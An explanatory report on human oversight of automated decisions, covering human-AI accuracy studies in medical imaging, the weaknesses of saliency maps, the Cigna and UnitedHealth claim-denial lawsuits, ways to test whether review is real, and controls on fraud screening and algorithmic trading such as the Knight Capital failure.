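Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

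Two examples show the pattern. In identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can presumably tell when the AI has made a mistake, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

Later evidence partly supports this. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If models improve faster than doctors, adding a doctor will lower the score on more medical tasks.

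The knee study is an exception. The AI alone got 91% of diagnoses right, more than the clinicians alone, but together they got 96.4% right. One likely reason is that the clinicians could see each patient's medical history as well as the scan, which helped them correct the AI. The results are closer in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither was clearly worse than two radiologists. Radiologists still discussed the cases flagged by AI alone before recalling anyone.

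A person overseeing an AI can lower performance by trusting it too little as well as too much. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) argue in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that too little trust does more damage in medical imaging. Training doctors only to be suspicious of AI could therefore make performance worse.

Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's advice where it is most likely to mislead. In a simulation based on their data, withholding it for 16 of the 200 scans reduced misleading advice by 41.7% and helpful corrections by only 3.2%. But the clinicians' total mistakes fell by just 8.6%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that hiding advice helps when the human is better than the AI, but that showing everything is better when the AI is. Hospitals would need to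 know which is better at a given task before choosing whether to hide advice.

### Heat maps and their reliability

The usual way to explain an AI's reading of a scan is a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image mattered most. Like the Shapley values that lenders use, it is a post-hoc explanation. In the simplest version, software calculates for each pixel *i*

*Mᵢ* = |∂*f* / ∂*xᵢ*|,

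where *xᵢ* is the pixel's brightness and *f* is the model's score for, say, pneumonia. The result measures how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with high values appear in warm colours.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A faithful map should then have looked completely different. The simple version above passed this test, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map, mostly tracing the edges of objects. A doctor looking at such a map would see a plausible outline of the lungs whether or not the model had learned to detect pneumonia.

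Tests on medical images were also discouraging. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) examined eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. The researchers checked whether the maps found the diseased area, changed when the model was randomised, and stayed similar when it was retrained. Every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) found that all seven methods it tested were worse than radiologists at locating disease.

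When a map highlights the wrong part of an image, it may be correctly showing that the model relied on that part. The doctor would want to know this, but she cannot tell from the map whether the model or the map is at fault.

A study by Jabbour and colleagues found no clear evidence that explanations help doctors catch bad AI advice. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some received advice from deliberately biased AI, and some also saw image-based explanations. The biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An outside doctor quoted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* found it interesting that explanations had not significantly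 reduced the harm.

### Accuracy instead of explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should not demand explanations at the expense of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because trials show that the drugs help. Medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. London wants regulators to check carefully how accurate an AI system is for a specific use.

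Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, based on the weaknesses of explanation tools. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and she may well assume it responded to the same signs she sees. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, but think explanations can still help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases.

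One reply is that validation can fail without anyone noticing. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the first as riskier only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A drug stays the same after its trial, but software's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

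Explanations can also reveal why a model that passes its tests shouldn't be trusted. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that models had learned to recognise features such as text markers on X-rays, which differed between the sources of the images. This fits the use that Ghassemi and colleagues allow, and supports giving explanation tools to developers and auditors, but not giving every radiologist a heat map.

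Another difficulty with London's comparison is that drug trials measure what happens to patients, while many tests of medical AI measure only the software. The experiments above support Buijsman's objection that people may follow even accurate software when it is wrong. Sánchez therefore wants researchers to measure doctors' performance with and without the software, as MASAI did. For screening, that evidence seems more valuable than an explanation of each result. A woman recalled for more tests needs to know what the radiologist saw and what happens next, and a biopsy will show whether she has cancer more reliably than a heat map.

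The AI Act largely fits this view. Imaging software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so Article 86's right to an explanation does not normally cover it. The duties on information and oversight will still apply.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer who relies on AI every day may become worse at the task itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied this at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

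This is a large drop, about a fifth, but the study was not randomised, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs further testing. In another trial Sánchez describes, using AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the software is always available.

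The loss matters more for oversight, because a doctor needs that skill to notice what the software has missed. MASAI provides little evidence about this danger, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, and so did about half their sessions unaided. Hospitals that adopt the system permanently will not get this unaided practice unless they schedule it. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening.

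### What the AI Act asks about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bias occurs where the system is used, and the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions there. A software company can't, for example, stop a hospital from giving a tired radiologist too many scans to read.

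Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together, so that hospitals too would have to address the factors they control.

They also warn that providers may try to meet the duty just by displaying a notice. The knee study suggests a notice would achieve little, since its clinicians received a warning, made the mistakes anyway and then denied being misled. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness measures have to work because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a provider could go too far and design software that makes doctors reject good advice.

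Enforcement would be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and check the time recorded for each decision for signs of inattention. In many fields nobody can say what the right decision would have been, but in imaging, biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show who was right.

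They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to trust it too little. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose such a costly requirement on all high-risk systems. A screening programme could do much of this testing at modest cost. Its radiologists could record one opinion before seeing the AI's marks and another afterwards. Comparing both with the later diagnoses would show how often the marks had corrected the radiologists and how often they had misled them.

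## Health insurance claims: telling real human review from nominal review

Doctors who review claims for American health insurers work under very different conditions from radiologists who read mammograms. They don't meet the patient, they rarely find out whether a refusal was a mistake, and their employer saves money when they refuse a claim. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds. Lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth concern whether doctors made the decisions or just signed what software had proposed.

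### Cigna's PxDx

In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the Cigna doctor who signed the refusal had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month.

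The refusal came from a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and proposes a denial if they don't match. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they approved these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

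An explainability requirement would have changed little, because anyone with the list could say why the software had flagged a claim. Van Terheyden needed someone to consider his case properly. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

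Cigna called the article "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The company says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Even on this account, the doctors were largely repeating a comparison the software had already made.

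In March 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the main claim, for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna, the court found nothing in the plaintiffs' plans that prohibited a system like PxDx. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went ahead. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status in late October, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

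### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government's health benefits, mainly to older people. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow the estimate whatever the patient's condition. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* adds the allegation that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who didn't follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by STAT, a health news site, that managers wanted stays to be within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay.

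UnitedHealth Group denies using nH Predict to refuse care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve a stay but not refuse one. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who decide without relying on the tool. It also says coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and help choose the date of the next review.

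Even if all this is accurate, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose it predicts a 17-day stay for a patient, and her coordinator schedules a review for day 17. If it had predicted 25 days, her need for daily skilled care might not have been reviewed until day 25. A doctor could judge every case independently and still end more stays early because the predictions led to earlier reviews. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the dates.

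In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two rest on a statement in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide who made the decisions, but not whether the patients needed more care.

Most of the evidence the plaintiffs are allowed to see is about the organisation. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, on how the company evaluates and pays the staff involved, and on what its internal AI Review Board did (*Order*, 2026). The court refused to order disclosure of the source code, which it considered irrelevant to a contract claim. It also cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after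 hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the allegation, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the software may not have caused the increase.

The case was still at an early stage in September 2026, and neither court had decided whether the human review was genuine. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) notes that the court had not certified a class, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October.

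### What the law asks of the reviewer

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the matter, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this rule. Its weakness is that a doctor can meet the licensing requirement while signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software used in the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it. A doctor who saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code could not meet this standard.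 But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator still has to find out whether a clinician who opened the file considered what was in it.

The law also leaves out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and Medicare Advantage plans, including those in the nH Predict case. A federal rule in force since 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. Under Medicare's guidance on the rule, a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage. Some other states have passed similar laws. Since July 2026, for example, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment.

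### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials a month and wants a doctor to spend ten minutes on each. That takes a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the insurer needs about 104 of them. With *R* reviewers and *D* denials a month, the time available for each denial, in minutes, is

*t* = 160 × 60 × *R* ÷ *D*.

| Full-time reviewers | Time for each of 100,000 denials |
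|---|---|
| 104 | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 10 | 58 seconds |
| 1 | 6 seconds |

Ten reviewers could spend the full ten minutes on only 9,600 of the 100,000 cases. At the speed reported for Cigna, one doctor could sign all of them in about 33 hours, less than a working week.

By the same formula, naviHealth's 122 medical directors could do about 117,000 ten-minute reviews a month if they did nothing else. Whether that is enough depends on how many cases they receive. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on the number of notices ending coverage, which would allow a rough check.

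Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would be inefficient and require hiring many more doctors. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review costs $200, refusing such a claim costs the insurer more than paying it, which is what Cigna had done until then.

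A strict duty to review would therefore probably lead insurers to deny fewer small claims rather than hire thousands of new reviewers. They would pay for some tests that nobody needed, and premiums might rise. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care. But an insurer can always pay a claim it cannot afford to review, so a shortage of doctors doesn't make the duty impossible to meet. An insurer could also return a claim with a missing or wrong code and ask for a correction, without judging whether the patient needed the test. Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but their system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

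### What effective review requires

A reviewer needs more than time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

*Power* means a Cigna doctor can take one claim out of a batch and have it paid, without a manager reversing her decision. *Access* means she can see why the patient's own doctor ordered the test. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which builds on this work, divides access into three parts. The information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Former Cigna doctors said they had none of the patient's records, so even an attentive doctor could not have known that a blood test was justified.

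Self-control depends mainly on time and attention. A tired or rushed doctor may intend to read every file but start clicking through them without reading. People are also bad at monitoring passively for long periods, so even a reviewer with ten minutes per case might stop paying attention after 300 correct proposals in a row.

Reviewers' intentions depend partly on their incentives. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. If naviHealth's staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, as STAT reported, a coordinator who approved an extra week for a frail patient would have missed her target. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output. An insurer could instead judge reviewers by how often a second doctor, working from the full record, agrees with them.

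The framework also distinguishes people who check individual outputs as they appear from people who watch for patterns and change the system. Both matter for a list like PxDx, which repeats its mistakes. If it omits a legitimate reason for a vitamin D test, a specialist can correct the entry for all later patients, while a claims reviewer has to catch the mistake in each affected claim. But the specialist cannot foresee every unusual patient, so someone still has to read individual files.

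### Testing whether the review is real

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check compliance with the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can work through a checklist of questions, such as whether reviewers have had training and whether there is a stop button. Researchers can instead test whether reviewers notice bad outputs and overrule them. Checklists cost little, but Cigna might have passed one, since its reviewers were qualified doctors who worked from written policies and could refuse to sign. Tests give better evidence but need expert staff, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat them as its software and employees change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

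The AI Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not the handling of private claims. The same kinds of evidence would still work for claims, and an insurer's records already contain some of them.

Time per case is the easiest sign of real review to measure. A very low figure can rule out real review. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is enough for ten-minute reviews of only 600 claims, or 0.2% of the total. A high figure is much weaker evidence that review was real, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A target for minutes per case gives reviewers a reason to do this.

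The override rate, the share of proposed denials that the reviewer reverses, is also easy to measure but harder to interpret. In the invented example below, each reviewer sees 1,000 proposed denials and never reverses a correct one.

| | Good software, attentive reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 10 | 180 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 5% |
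| Denials reversed | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 1 | 171 |

The override rate is 0.9% in both cases. A high rate is ambiguous too, because it may come from bad software or from a reviewer who reverses good decisions.

Planted errors can tell the two reviewers apart. The insurer adds proposed denials that independent doctors have already found to be wrong, and counts how many the reviewer catches. If she catches a share *d* of the planted errors and her override rate is *r*, then the share of all proposed denials that are wrong is roughly

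*e* = *r* ÷ *d*.

For the inattentive reviewer, this gives 0.9% ÷ 5%, or 18%, which matches the 180 wrong denials in the table. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that she seldom reverses correct denials. It would be rough in practice, since a test with 100 planted errors would yield only five catches.

A good planted error would resemble van Terheyden's claim, with codes that don't match the list but a medical record that justifies the test. A doctor who sees only the codes would fail however hard she concentrated, so the planted case would also show whether she had the facts she needed. An obvious error, such as a claim for a pregnancy test on a man, would show only whether she was paying attention. The insurer must remove planted cases before any letters go out, and should mix in correct denials so that nobody can pass by reversing everything.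 Reviewers who suspect they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

Reversals on appeal involve real patients, but very few patients appeal. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, reports that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected 5% of PxDx denials to be appealed. The Hospitalist reports that the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges a 90% error rate for nH Predict, based on the share of denials reversed after a medical professional reviewed them.

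That figure covers only appealed denials. If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180 times, 90% of the appeals succeed, but nobody has checked the other 99,800 cases. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the patient's doctor may have sent new records. Still, if patients keep winning appeals over the same test, the insurer should reconsider its rule for that test.

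A regulator could learn more by drawing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, and having independent doctors read the full records. If they found 60 mistakes in 400 cases, the estimated error rate would be about 15%, plus or minus three or four percentage points. At ten minutes per case, the review would take one doctor about 67 hours, less than half a month's work.

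## Fraud screening and automated trading: decisions too fast for human approval

An insurer can take a few more minutes over a claim, but a bank has to accept or refuse a card payment while the customer waits at the till. Trading software places orders even faster. People can't approve these decisions one at a time, so they have to exercise control before or after each decision.

### How a bank blocks a payment

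Screening software compares each payment with what the bank knows about the card, the shop and the customer's habits, and scores how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold the bank has set in advance, the software refuses the payment or requires further proof, such as confirmation in the bank's app. Otherwise the payment goes through. People become involved later, when an analyst examines the alert, a customer phones to complain, or a cardholder reports a payment she doesn't recognise. The bank uses these cases to retrain the software and adjust the threshold.

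A hypothetical bank screens 10 million payments a month, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. That gives 9,000 correct alerts and 99,900 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are correct, and the bank blocks about 11 honest payments for every fraud it stops.

The software still classifies 99% of payments correctly. But a program that approved every payment would be correct 99.9% of the time, so a bank that published only its accuracy would reveal almost nothing. The share of alerts that are false and the share of fraud that gets through are much more informative.

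At ten minutes per alert, the bank needs about 113 full-time analysts. If customers settled nine alerts in ten themselves through the app, 11 analysts could handle the rest. The threshold matters even more, as these invented figures for the same 10 million payments show:

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest payments flagged | Alerts | Share that are fraud | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
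| Low | 95% | 3% | 309,200 | 3% | 322 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 108,900 | 8% | 113 |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 26,980 | 26% | 28 |

The most important human decision is therefore where to put the threshold. If a fraud costs the bank *L* and a wrongly blocked payment costs it *c*, the bank saves money by blocking any payment whose probability of fraud is above

*c* ÷ (*c* + *L*).

With *c* at €15 and *L* at €285, the bank should block a payment when the probability of fraud is 5% or higher. If shops or cardholders bore €150 of each loss, *L* would fall to €135 and the threshold would rise to 10%. The calculation includes the harm to a customer stranded at a petrol station only to the extent that it costs the bank money.

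New EU rules are likely to push thresholds down. Lawmakers agreed on a Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that the regulation strengthens transaction monitoring, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers. Finologee, a software supplier, calls monitoring under the regulation "a direct liability trigger". The bank receiving a transfer may also withhold the money if it has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud, though a mismatch between the payee's name and account is not enough alone.

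The Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026, but *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted a few days later that Parliament still had to vote on it. Its rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. A bank that has to pay for more of the fraud it misses has good reason to block more honest customers, unless blocking them becomes expensive too.

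### What a bank can tell a blocked customer

A rejected borrower who learns that an income of €65,000 would have got her the loan can raise her income and become a safer customer. If a thief learns that a payment below €400 would have gone through, he can keep his next payment under that amount and look like a safer customer while still committing fraud.

A thief can also find a limit by trial and error, but this takes longer. If he knows that the bank refuses payments above some amount between zero and €1,000, and he halves the range with each attempt, he needs seven attempts to find the limit to within €10. The bank may well block the card before he finishes. If his first attempt is refused and the explanation states the limit, he doesn't need the other six. A real model weighs many facts together, which makes guessing harder and a detailed explanation more valuable to the thief.

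Fraudsters already learn from refusals, commonly by trying stolen card numbers on small purchases to see which ones still work. This makes the banks' fear that explanations would help fraudsters credible, but it doesn't show how much they would help. There is little public evidence on that, and banks have a reason not to publish what they know. The danger also depends on which fact the bank discloses. Learning that the amount was too high would help a thief more than learning that the phone was unfamiliar, because he can easily lower the amount but can't easily use the customer's own phone.

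EU payments law already deals with this conflict. Under Article 68 of the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank that blocks a card must tell the customer and give its reasons. The bank may withhold this information only if it can show that disclosure would compromise objectively justified security reasons or break another law.

Even where the exception applies, the bank can tell the customer that its fraud screening stopped the payment, so she knows she has not run out of money. It can also tell her whether any money has left her account, how to prove her identity and try again, and how to reach an employee who can release the payment. None of this reveals the threshold. The new regulation will also entitle customers to human support, not just a chatbot, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

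This is probably all most people want for a single €40 purchase, but someone whose account the bank has frozen for weeks needs more. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where an authority or court reviews the information, could serve as a model.

### Why the AI Act exempts fraud detection

Annex III of the AI Act exempts financial fraud-detection software from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Ordinary card screening would probably fall outside the category anyway, since judging whether a payment is genuine differs from judging whether someone can repay a debt. The exemption matters more for loan applications, where the two tasks overlap.

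The Act's preamble only partly explains why fraud detection is excluded. *Recital 58* says that credit scoring can cut people off from money, housing or electricity and can discriminate against them. It then excludes fraud detection that EU law provides for, but does not argue that such software is harmless. The reason is probably that financial rules already require banks to look for fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exemption to systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, such as a tool that spots forged payslips. The tool stays exempt even if the bank uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If it wrongly flags an honest applicant's payslip, she could therefore be refused a loan without having a right to an explanation under the AI Act, although the GDPR might still help her. McCann FitzGerald's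 *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that software for pricing health and life insurance is not exempt, even if it also detects fraud.

The Commission treats public benefits differently. Its draft examples classify software that flags possible fraud in benefit applications as high-risk, even though a caseworker investigates each flag, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A false alarm at a bank can also cause a loan application to be delayed or refused. The exemption is easy to defend for a card payment that the customer can repeat a minute later, but much harder to defend for a refused loan.

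### What EU law requires of trading firms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to control the risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

The controls begin before an algorithm trades. Under RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted in 2016, a firm must check in a separate test environment that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of products the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses.

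Once the algorithm is running, automatic checks block any order that is too large or priced too far from set limits, and cap the number of messages the firm can send. Another control disables the system after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market at once, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". After trading, the firm compares its records with the markets' records, and once a year it reviews the whole arrangement.

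People therefore decide what the algorithm may do and when to stop it, but they don't approve individual orders or need a full explanation of each one. Compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a faulty software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

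Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

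When trading began, orders reaching the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

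The technology team then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

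A working limit on the account would have helped most. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second. The table lists what went wrong alongside the European controls, which did not yet exist and would not have applied to an American broker.

| What went wrong | Control in RTS 6 | Probable effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| One server kept the old code | Testing and authorisation before an update | Uncertain, because a test elsewhere could have missed the forgotten server |
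| The router repeated completed orders | Automatic shutdown after too many repetitions | An early stop, if the control counted the router's repeated orders |
| The $2 million limit stopped nothing | Automatic block on orders that threaten the firm's risk limits | A stop within seconds |
| Staff had to notice the problem on a screen | Alert within five seconds | An early warning, with positions of about $12 million |
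| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | Cancellation of all orders and a shutdown plan | An earlier end, but no reversal of completed trades |

If someone had needed five minutes to react, the positions would have reached about $740 million at the same pace. An automatic limit is therefore much more useful here than a person with a stop button.

American law already required automatic limits in 2012. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) said was the first penalty under that rule. Such rules can be feasible and still fail if a firm checks only that its controls exist.

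### What regulators changed in 2026

EU supervisors checked trading firms' limits in 2024, two years after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices. They found that most firms had them, but ran them in different ways and not always robustly. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, responded to these findings in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

ESMA recommends that firms check the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends, as well as each order, so that a loop cannot exceed the original amount. This addresses the fault that ruined Knight. ESMA also distinguishes "soft blocks", which warn traders but let them continue, from "hard blocks", which no trader may override without a thorough review of the limit. Firms must have hard blocks, because a hurried trader can click through a warning.

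ESMA also closes a loophole like the one the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR. The rules on algorithmic trading apply when an algorithm sets an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out.

AI trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year. ESMA still thinks that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The explanations are for the firm's own staff and its supervisors, who could use them to correct a faulty algorithm.

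### What limits and stop functions miss

Businesses already oversee fraud screening and trading decisions that are made too fast for a person to approve, using preset limits, monitoring, a stop function and later review. This works partly because both fields involve things software can count, such as euros, shares and repeated orders. Such limits are harder to write for an AI agent that sends emails.

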